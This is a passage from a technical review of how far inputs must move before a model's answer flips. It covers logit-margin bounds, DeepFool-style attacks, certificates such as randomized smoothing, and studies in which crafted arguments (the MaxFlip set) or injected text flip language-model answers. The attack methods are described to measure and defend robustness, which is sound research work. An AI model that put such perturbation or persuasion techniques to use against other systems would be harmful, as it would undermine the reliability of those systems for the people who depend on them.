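On diverse prompts, the bound mostly measured how flat the distribution was, and answers with larger margins tended to have smaller bounds. This is hard to reconcile with a diagram in the same paper, which pairs a flat distribution with a small bound. On confident predictions, answers with larger margins tended to have larger bounds. When one token holds nearly all the probability, the bound depends on the probability left to its competitors, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The bound therefore tends to rank answers' fragility in the wrong order on diverse prompts, and is a sensible guide to flips only when the model is already confident.

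Like the exact distance, the bound tends to be larger when the competitors' output vectors are closer to the leader's. In a simulation that kept all probabilities fixed, the researchers moved the output vectors of the ten strongest competitors halfway toward the leader's, and then away from it by the same amount. For 90% of prompts, the bound was highest with the vectors close together and lowest with them far apart. D(j) also increases as the vectors get closer, because a given gap is then harder to close.

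The paper also reports that prompts revised to raise both accuracy and the bound held up better when the researchers reworded questions or rearranged the worked examples in the prompt. On ambiguous MMLU questions, such rewording and rearranging reduced performance by 30% with the original prompts and 10% with the revised ones. But the average logit margin also rose, from 1.5 to 4.0 nats, and the paper describes its table of these results as illustrative, so the comparison can't show that the bound provides any information beyond the margin.

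A wrong answer can also have a large bound. In one arithmetic problem about a man trimming trees, adding the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, while the bound rose from 8.2 to 47.0 and the margin from 3.25 to 5.23 nats. The baseline bound and margin did not indicate that one extra clause would be enough to change the answer.

### Estimates for earlier layers and input embeddings

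Further back in the network, the logits are no longer linear in the thing that moves. The same is true of the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. We can still write the gap to competitor j as a function g(x) = z(a) − z(j) and ask how steeply it falls at the current point. The gradient ∇g collects the slopes in all directions, and its length is the steepest slope. If the slope stayed the same all the way to the tie, the distance would be

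D(j) ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The formula was exact for the last hidden state because the gradient there equals w(a) − w(j) at every point. If we measure the size of a move by the largest change in any one coordinate, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

DeepFool applies this estimate repeatedly. At each step, it computes the distance to every competitor, moves to the nearest estimated boundary, and recomputes the gaps and gradients there. Once the label changes, it lengthens the total movement by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. The perturbation it finds still flips the answer, so its length is an upper bound on the flip distance.

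A better search makes that upper bound tighter. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. A cruder method, which takes a single step of the same size for every image, needed 4.7%. The second figure alone would make the classifier look about 25 times as robust. The next section covers the use of these searches as attacks.

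The one-step estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose the gap after moving a distance t is 2 tanh(3(1 − t)), which starts almost level and then drops. At the start the gap is 1.99 and falls at a rate of only 0.059 per unit, so the estimated distance to the boundary is about 34 units, but the true distance is 1 unit. If the gap instead falls steeply at first and then levels off, the estimate is too small. Where the slope is zero, the formula gives no estimate. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026), which uses the formula to monitor small image classifiers, defines it only for points with a non-zero gradient.

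Language models seem to have level stretches of this kind. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the internal states of two prompts after the first layer and replaced one with a series of blends that moved gradually toward the other. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and Qwen2-0.5B's top prediction was "quiet". The second prompt ended in "in" instead of "very", and the top prediction was "a". The output hardly changed when the blend was close to either prompt's state, but it changed sharply in between. The difference between the two top tokens' logits showed the same pattern.

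Across a thousand pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training, while untrained models changed almost evenly along the path. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma. A gradient taken on one of these plateaus would place the boundary much too far away. The experiment followed only the straight line from one prompt to another, and the nearest flip might lie in another direction, so it does not give the flip distance.

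Hein and Andriushchenko approach the distance from below. If the gap g can't fall faster than L anywhere within a radius R of x, then it can't reach zero before a distance of g / L. The limit L is called a local Lipschitz constant, and since it covers only the ball of radius R, the guarantee ends at R too. A larger ball extends the guarantee but may take in steeper ground. With a gap of 2 and some invented slopes, the trade-off looks like this:

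| Radius R | Steepest slope L within R | g / L | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best choice of R guarantees that this competitor can't win within a distance of 0.6. The smallest such distance across all competitors is a lower bound on the flip distance. For a linear classifier, the bound equals the exact formula. The original theorem required the scores to have a gradient at every point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to networks with ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly where a unit switches on.

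L is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived limits for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with a single hidden layer. They warn that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers, and they describe their kernel bound as "not very tight". A language model has dozens of layers. Any limit that holds across all of them is likely to be far steeper than the actual slopes near a given prompt, which shrinks the guaranteed distance toward zero. Such a small lower bound is true but tells us little, because the nearest flip may still be far away. Estimating L from a sample of points, instead of proving a limit, no longer gives a guarantee.

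### Jumps at floating-point scale

All these estimates treat the gap as a continuous function of the input, but a computer evaluates it with limited precision, so at a small enough scale the result changes in jumps. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shifted the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in minute steps along one sensitive direction and recorded the final hidden state after each step. The median slope between neighbouring steps was exactly 0, while the mean reached 8.84 million in one setting. Most steps were lost to rounding, but a step that survived could set off further rounding differences in layer after layer. Dividing the resulting jump in the hidden state by the minute step gives an enormous slope.

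The jumps were small. The largest drift of the final state that the study reports is about 0.015. In that setting, the average margin was 0.54 nats and the average of the lowest margins was 0.50. In the other three settings, the two averages agreed to four decimal places. On that evidence, jumps of this kind are much too weak to flip an answer with an ordinary margin. They also differ from the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, which develop in training and span much of the distance between two prompts.

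The jumps decide the outcome when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits, then mapped which token won on a grid that extended 10⁻⁸ in each direction in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The maps contained between 779 and 866 separate patches, whereas a smooth boundary would look like a straight line at this scale. About 16% of neighbouring cell pairs had different winners. The experiment used one artificial near-tie, so it doesn't show how often real prompts produce one.

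Direction also stopped mattering at this scale. The embedding could move about 10⁻¹⁰ before the final state changed at all, and this held along all 4,096 directions tested, although their sensitivities in exact arithmetic ranged from nearly 0 to 615. Within one plane the distance varied by a factor of four. (The paper's text calls this four orders of magnitude, but its own figures run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹.)

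At larger scales, the decision boundary looks smooth again. With perturbations of 0.1, the more sensitive directions had the larger effects. Adding a little random noise and averaging 100 runs lowered one sensitivity estimate from above 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical 615. At very small scales, where the boundary is irregular, the smallest perturbation that flips the answer depends on rounding error, and a slightly larger one may flip it back.

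Rounding makes the estimated slope between two very close inputs either zero or far too large, so the step between them has to be well above the rounding scale. A Lipschitz bound derived for exact arithmetic must also allow for rounding. If rounding can move each logit by up to ε, we should subtract 2ε from the logit gap before dividing by the Lipschitz constant L.

### Counting edits to a text

A slightly changed input embedding usually corresponds to no text, because each token has one fixed embedding. For text, the natural measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The flip distance of a prompt is the smallest number of edits that changes the answer. The unit must be stated here too, because the count can depend on it. Mistyping "of" as "off" is one edit in either letters or words, but a one-letter misspelling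 that breaks a word into three tokens is one edit in letters and several in tokens.

Edits to a prompt are discrete, so the distance is a whole number, and a very fragile answer can have the same distance of 1 as a much firmer one. A search over discrete edits also can't follow a gradient directly. The gradient at the input embeddings can suggest a promising direction, but there may be no token in that direction.

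Edits of the same size can also change the meaning by very different amounts. Replacing "grey" with "gray" and replacing "now" with "not" in "the drug is now recommended" are both one-letter edits, but the first leaves the meaning unchanged, while the second should flip the answer. Six pairs of prompts from Janiak and colleagues show the same thing with whole words, since the prompts in each pair differ only in the last word. Changing "he was" to "he had" in a sentence about a man looking at his watch moved the top prediction from "late" to "been", with a sharp jump on the way. Changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" produced no jump. An edit count measures fragility only if the search excludes edits that change the right answer, and identifying those edits requires judgement about meaning.

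Even with the permitted edits settled, finding the exact minimum soon becomes impossible. To show that the distance is 3, one has to run every prompt that is one or two edits away and find no flip. Take a prompt of 100 tokens or 400 letters, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a machine that tests 1,000 prompts per second. Counting substitutions only:

| Number of edits | Letter substitutions | Time | Token substitutions | Time |
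|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 5 million | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 50 million | 14 hours | 12 trillion | 390 years |
| 3 | 165 billion | 5 years | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 640 million years |

Finding the exact distance is therefore realistic only when one edit flips the answer, or perhaps two if the edits are single letters. Beyond that, a partial search that finds a flip gives an upper bound on the distance. If it finds none, it doesn't give a lower bound, because it may have skipped an edit that flips the answer. In practice, researchers mostly fix a list of edits in advance and count how many answers change, which gives a flip rate but not the distance.

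## Adversarial robustness and random disturbance

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its answers under perturbations that someone has chosen in order to change them. Researchers usually report it as robust accuracy, and flip distances determine this figure completely. A model answers an item correctly under every perturbation up to size t exactly when its original answer is correct and the item's flip distance is greater than t:

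robust accuracy at t = share of items with a correct answer and D(x) > t

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the same quantity through the distance to the nearest error, which is zero if the model is already wrong. Both versions assume that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Here is an invented test of five questions:

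| Question | Original answer | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.3 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.8 |
| 3 | Correct | 1.5 |
| 4 | Correct | 2.4 |
| 5 | Wrong | 1.9 |

Robust accuracy starts at 80% and falls to 60% at size 0.3, 40% at 0.8, 20% at 1.5 and zero at 2.4. Question 5 never counts, however far its answer is from flipping. Measuring one distance per question therefore gives the whole curve, rather than the single point that a test at one size would give.

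Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two approaches on image classifiers. They estimated a distance for each of 10,000 test images and calculated the share that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255, a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in any pixel. They compared this share with the robust accuracy measured with a standard set of attacks of that size. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes.

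### What attacks and certificates prove

An attack such as DeepFool searches for a perturbation that flips the answer. If it succeeds, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the flip distance. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no perturbation below a stated size flips the answer. If an attack succeeds at size 0.7 and a certificate covers sizes up to 0.3, the flip distance is between 0.3 and 0.7, but we don't know whether the answer would survive every perturbation of size 0.5.

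A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to a flip, and the same is true of an incomplete search over edits that finds no flip. For a whole test, the share of items that stay correct under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share that are both correct and certified is a lower bound.

Researchers have mistaken failed attacks for evidence of robustness before. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for image classifiers, such as compressing the image first. These defences had seemed to work because they made gradients vanish, which stops attacks that follow the gradient but leaves nearby errors in place. They also did not improve robustness to random noise, so a noise test, which uses no gradient, could have exposed them early. The plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found in language models could stall a gradient search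 in the same way.

Exact verification can determine whether any flip exists within a given radius. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, it is feasible only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A language model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers produces about 13 million activations for a 100-token prompt, counting only the output of each layer. Networks above the limit need conservative methods, such as the Lipschitz bound in the previous section.

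### Random noise and the nearest flip

Most disturbances in ordinary use are not chosen by an adversary. How often they flip an answer depends on both the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's shape. For a flat boundary, the relation between distance and flip rate is exact.

Let D be the distance from the input to the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise, which changes every coordinate independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary brings the input closer to it. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this part is also normally distributed with standard deviation s, however many coordinates there are. The answer flips when it exceeds D:

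flip rate = Φ(−D/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the original answer is correct, the flip rate is also the error rate. A rate of 1% means D is 2.33 times s, because Φ(−2.33) is 0.01.

The full noise vector is much longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of n squared coordinates, each averaging s², so its typical length is s√n. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 64s.

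| Flip rate under noise | Flip distance | Typical noise length ÷ flip distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28s | 50 |
| 1% | 2.33s | 28 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 21 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 13 |

Lowering the flip rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to a flip. An answer can therefore withstand almost all random noise and still be close to a flip.

This applies directly to the last hidden state of a language model, where the boundary between any two tokens is flat. In the earlier example, the nearest competitor was at a distance of 1. Noise flips the answer to that competitor 1% of the time when s is 0.43, which gives the noise a typical length of about 27. This is more than two-fifths of the state's length of 64, yet the noise rarely causes that flip, while a movement of length 1 in the right direction is enough. Each additional competitor has its own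 boundary, so the total flip rate lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of them all.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures how far an input must move in a random direction before the answer changes. If the boundary is flat and the input has n dimensions, this distance is on the order of √n times the flip distance, because a random step makes little progress toward the boundary. If an adversary can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the required length is about √(n/m) times the flip distance. An adversary confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the flip distance. For four image networks, the average length measured at 1% was 1.04 to 1.10 times this prediction.

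### What curvature and text change

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also covers boundaries that curve gently enough. This condition is strict. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, a ball with a radius at least 20,000 times the flip distance must fit against the boundary at every point, on both sides. The researchers drew cross-sections that looked nearly flat, but they did not estimate the curvature in all dimensions, which is difficult. Cross-sections can mislead because the same boundary can look flat in one plane and highly curved in others, as those around a single image in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) show.

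If there is no limit on the boundary's curvature, a flip rate of 1% is compatible with very different distances. If the original answer holds only inside a ball around the input, the boundary is about 66s away, close to the typical length of the noise. If a different answer occupies a thin spike that reaches almost to the input, the distance is near zero, yet the noise hardly ever lands in the spike.

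Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which an image classifier mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of an image, then searched for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the distance they found was close to what a flat boundary would predict. A handwritten-digit classifier was an exception, because training on attacked images had made it more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.

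One of their pictures, a panda, also shows the limits of the prediction. The classifier labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a flip to that label at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at the poodle label found a flip at 0.189, which makes the formula reasonably accurate for that boundary. But a search for any error found a closer boundary, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

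If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s causes errors 1% of the time, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much of a Gaussian distribution lies near a given region. The result limits the distance to an error from a typical noisy copy, but not from the original input.

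This geometry doesn't apply to text edits, where the difference between random and worst-case edits depends on how many of the possible edits flip the answer. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 single-letter substitutions in the 400-letter prompt from the previous section flips the answer. The flip distance is then 1, the smallest possible, although a random substitution has only a 0.01% chance of causing the flip. A test of 1,000 different random substitutions would miss it nine times out of ten. With a flat boundary, the normal curve lets us calculate the flip rate at one noise level from the rate at another, but for text, the flip rate for one random edit doesn't determine the rate for two or three.

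### Certificates from random noise

Random noise can also supply a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and return the most frequent answer. This vote amounts to a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the top answer wins a share pA of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up wins pB, no perturbation shorter than

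R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the result of the vote. With s = 0.5 and shares of 80% and 15%, R is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04), or 0.47. With 99% and 1%, it is 1.16.

The case of two answers shows why. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the top answer loses votes as copies leave its region. Among all regions that contain a share pA of the original cloud, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length δ, the top answer therefore keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/s), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than s · Φ⁻¹(pA). At 99% agreement, the certified radius is 2.33s, as in the flat-boundary formula, but here it is a minimum for boundaries of every shape. For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the true flip distance.

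The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original model, which may well flip within the radius. It also costs accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images and obtained these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Accuracy of the same smoothed classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
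| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

The procedure can't run every possible noisy copy, so it estimates pA from a sample and allows a small risk of error, 0.1% in these experiments. This limits the certified radius even when the votes are unanimous. A hundred unanimous votes certify a radius of 1.5s, and 100,000 certify 3.8s. The ImageNet certificates used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds per image.

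The number of samples required is a serious obstacle for language models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls such sample sizes impractical for large models that read both images and text, and studies how the certified radius depends on the number of samples. Because these models write free text, the paper adds a step that sorts their replies into classes so that they can be counted as votes.

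For text, the noise has to consist of changes to words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, keep a random selection of the words, replace the others with similar ones, and let a language model classify many such versions. If an adversary has changed some words, a version keeps at least one of them with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of words, k the number kept, d the number changed, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k words from n. In the simplest case, each answer's share of the vote can shift by at most Δ, so the leading answer is safe if its lead is more than 2Δ. This is the argument that gave 2ε for the logit margin.

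Suppose a text has 20 words, each version keeps 4 of them, and the vote is 90% to 10%. Changing one word gives a 2Δ of 40 percentage points, changing two gives 74, and changing three gives 102. The lead is 80 points, so the certificate covers any two changed words. If each version keeps 10 words, changing one word already gives 100 points, so there is no certificate. Keeping fewer words allows larger certificates but makes the text harder to classify, and a model that reads every word gets no certificate from this method, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out.

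CluCERT's abstract reports larger certificates and less computation than earlier methods, but the guarantee covers only replaced words, not inserted or deleted ones. It also applies to a shortened text, from which a language model has removed the less informative words, and an edit to the full text could change which words remain. Replacing a changed word with a synonym can still reveal the change, whereas a blank would hide it completely. CluCERT multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for the stability of the replacements, and a smaller factor produces a larger certificate. The certificate is reliable only if this product limits the shift in votes, which CluCERT assumes.

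### When the logit margin ranks items by distance

Attacks and certificates take many runs of the model per item, whereas the logit margin takes one. Ngnawé and colleagues asked when the margin can be used in place of the flip distance. They call a model margin-consistent if ranking all items by margin gives the same order as ranking them by flip distance.

Their theorem states that a margin threshold can identify the fragile items, for every perturbation size that might define "fragile", if and only if margin consistency holds. Suppose one image has a distance of 0.2 and a margin of 3, and another has a distance of 0.5 and a margin of 1. At size 0.3 only the first image is fragile, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the second. A single pair in the wrong order therefore means that no threshold works for some size. If all pairs are in the right order, the margin of the fragile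 item farthest from its flip works as the threshold.

The researchers tested 32 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all trained on attacked images to make them more robust. They estimated the distances with an attack, so the estimates are upper bounds. The two orders agreed strongly in 30 of the classifiers, with Kendall correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.75 means that seven pairs in eight are in the same order. For attacks of size 8/255, the probability that a random fragile image had a smaller margin than a random firm one (the AUROC) was 0.93 to 0.98. A threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the firm ones.

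The other two classifiers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged 83% of their firm images. One of them had the third-highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so good robustness does not ensure that the margin is a good guide. Both were trained with methods that directly enlarge the input distance, which may or may not explain the low correlations. A small network trained on 5,000 images with known distances partly recovered the order of the distances from the classifiers' internal states, raising the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

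Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the output preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. Limiting how fast the margin can change with distance is not enough to ensure it. If the margin can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, one image could have a margin of 0.9 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, and another a margin of 0.4 at a distance of 0.5. Both respect the limit, but the image with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

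The study covers only image classifiers, and there are reasons to doubt that its results carry over to language models. The plateaus and sudden jumps that Janiak and colleagues observed are hard to reconcile with layers that preserve distances. The output vectors may also matter more in language models. Dividing each logit gap by the distance between output vectors changed the correlation by at most 0.04 for the image classifiers, but a language model's vocabulary contains some tokens whose vectors are nearly identical and others whose vectors are far apart. Language models also differ in having ordinary training. In image classifiers without special training, almost every item has a flip close by, so the order of the distances has little practical meaning.

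Edit distances cause a problem for the definition of margin consistency because they are whole numbers and often tie. Taken literally, the definition requires every prompt one edit from a flip to have exactly the same margin. A threshold can work under a weaker condition, in which every prompt one edit away has a smaller margin than every prompt two edits away, and so on. The published proof does not address ties, which are rare among images.

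### A search over arguments

An adversary can use a large perturbation. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give up correct answers when they read an argument for a wrong one. They had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for each wrong option of an MMLU question. The model then answered the question in a new session. If it was right, they gave it one of the arguments and had it answer again. The study used 2,052 questions from all 57 subjects, with greedy decoding and without extended reasoning.

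| Model | Flip rate, own arguments, all lengths | Flip rate, own ten-sentence arguments | Flip rate, curated arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 71.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 20.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 15.7% | 28.1% |

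These rates count only flips from correct to wrong. Larger Qwen models flipped less often, but Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Average rates ranged by subject from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. When the researchers told a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session, its flip rate rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

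It is hard to assign a flip distance to perturbations of this kind. Length, the obvious measure of size, made little difference on average, with one-sentence arguments flipping 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%. The three firmest models flipped slightly less often with longer arguments, though the differences were not statistically significant. The content of an argument matters, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The study did not measure logit margins, but answers that later flipped had initially contained more hedging words.

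The models also wrote arguments for one another. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the ten-sentence argument that flipped the most models, and they called the resulting challenge set MaxFlip. The selected arguments raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's increase of about 2 points was not statistically significant.

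An answer that survives one of these arguments might still flip under a better one. Each flip rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of questions that some argument of this kind could flip. MaxFlip raises that bound but does not reach the worst case, because it uses the same argument for every model instead of the most effective one for each. Its gains may also be smaller on a new model, since the researchers chose the arguments by their effect on the same seven models they tested.

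## Accuracy under perturbation and the flip rate

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation an adversary could choose. Most published tests are simpler. They apply one kind of perturbation to every question, score the new answers and report the change in accuracy. Newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in that figure, as happened when Wani and colleagues rotated images.

The accuracy change and the flip rate combine the same three kinds of flip in different ways:

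accuracy change = (wrong to correct) − (correct to wrong)

flip rate = (correct to wrong) + (wrong to correct) + (wrong to another wrong answer)

Each term is a share of all questions. Here is an invented test of 1,000 questions:

| Flip | Questions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 60 | −6.0 points |
| Wrong to correct | 55 | +5.5 points |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 25 | None |
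| All flips | 140 | −0.5 points |

Accuracy falls by half a percentage point under perturbation, while 14% of the answers flip. If the model answered 70% of the questions correctly before the perturbation, it answers 69.5% correctly afterward, but only 64% correctly both times.

The accuracy change can't be larger than the flip rate, so a flip rate of 2% limits the change to 2 percentage points. Every flip involves at least one wrong answer, so a model that is 95% accurate in both conditions can flip on at most 10% of the questions. For K rotations of the options, Ok and colleagues give a limit of K times the average error rate. This limit on the flip rate only partly explains why accurate models flip less. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, and it was still −0.88 on four-option tests where the model made enough errors for the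 limit to have no effect.

With only two options, an answer can't flip from one wrong option to another, so the accuracy change and the flip rate together determine how many flips went each way. With more options, we also need the share of answers that switched between wrong options. In the example, that share is 2.5%, so the share that went from correct to wrong is (14 − 2.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 6%.

The half-point fall could also easily be due to chance. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so accuracy on the larger set could easily be unchanged or higher. The individual flips are more certain. Under greedy decoding, if repeating the original run gives the original answers, the perturbation did change the answers to all 140 questions.

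### How much cancels in practice

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports the terms of this sum for six models on 3,360 French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) reports them for Huginn, a model that runs its internal state through the same layers many times. The paper compares Huginn's answers to 128 MMLU questions after four passes with its final answers.

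| Comparison | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong | Flip rate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, light French edits | 1.55% | 1.37% | 0.26% | 3.18% | −0.18 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, heavier French edits | 5.30% | 3.96% | 2.26% | 11.52% | −1.34 points |
| Huginn, four passes against the final answer | 5.5% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 47.7% | +13.3 points |

For Qwen3-32B, the flip rate is about eighteen times the accuracy change. Huginn's accuracy improved a great deal, but almost half of its answer changes were from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

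Other perturbations produce larger gaps. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) rotated the options of questions on hazardous knowledge for a model that scores options without generating text. On the computer-security questions, accuracy varied by only 0.8 points across four rotations, but the model kept the same answer through all four on just 62.6% of the questions. Testing more orders could lower this share but not raise it. In the original order, the model was wrong on 62.5% of the questions where its answer later changed, compared with 21.3% of those where it stayed the same.

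*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords questions and takes a majority vote over the rewordings. Even where the vote was exactly as accurate as the original answers, up to 23.12% of answers failed to match. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words. On every model tested, it changed about fifty answers but left net accuracy almost unchanged.

Two models with the same flip rate can also lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) placed a false health claim, labelled as unsupported by evidence, in front of 300 questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.0. Zhao and Yang attribute the difference to GPT-4.1-Nano more often switching away from correct answers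 and Qwen more often switching between wrong ones.

That may be right, but the paper doesn't give the counts that would show it. Qwen made about 58 flips and ended with 18 fewer correct answers. It could have lost 30 correct answers, gained 12 and switched between wrong answers 16 times, or lost 38, gained 20 and never switched between wrong answers. The difference between the two models is also only six questions out of 300. The results for each dataset are more informative. Qwen lost 19 points on classifying tweets about vaccines, lost 1 on biomedical research questions and gained 2 on medical exam questions, while GPT-4.1-Nano lost between 4 and 11 on all three. Averaging over datasets, like averaging over questions, can therefore hide a large local loss.

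### Meaningless text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* is the most extensive test of this cancellation. Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text in front of questions from four benchmarks. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions), and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

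The researchers built the added text from strings of three to eight random letters, leaving out any that occur in English. They made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each. Every model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. A smaller model graded the answers. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest setting for models where it can't be turned off.

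For each question i, the study calculates

Δ(i) = share correct with added text − share correct without it

The average of Δ(i) over all questions is the accuracy change. The study adds two measures. Instability is the average of |Δ(i)|, so gains and losses on different questions both count toward it. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, if every answer is fixed within each condition, instability is 11.5%, because 115 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The worst tenth contains 100 questions, of which 60 fell from right to wrong and the other 40 did not get worse, so worst-tail degradation is 60%. Neither measure counts the 25 switches between wrong answers. Instability also misses changes in accuracy that cancel out across the ten texts, because the study averages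 over the texts first. A model's flip rate could therefore be well above its instability.

These are the results for gpt-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3, after correction for sampling noise:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without text | Accuracy change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.5, GPQA-Diamond | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
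| gpt-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA-Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

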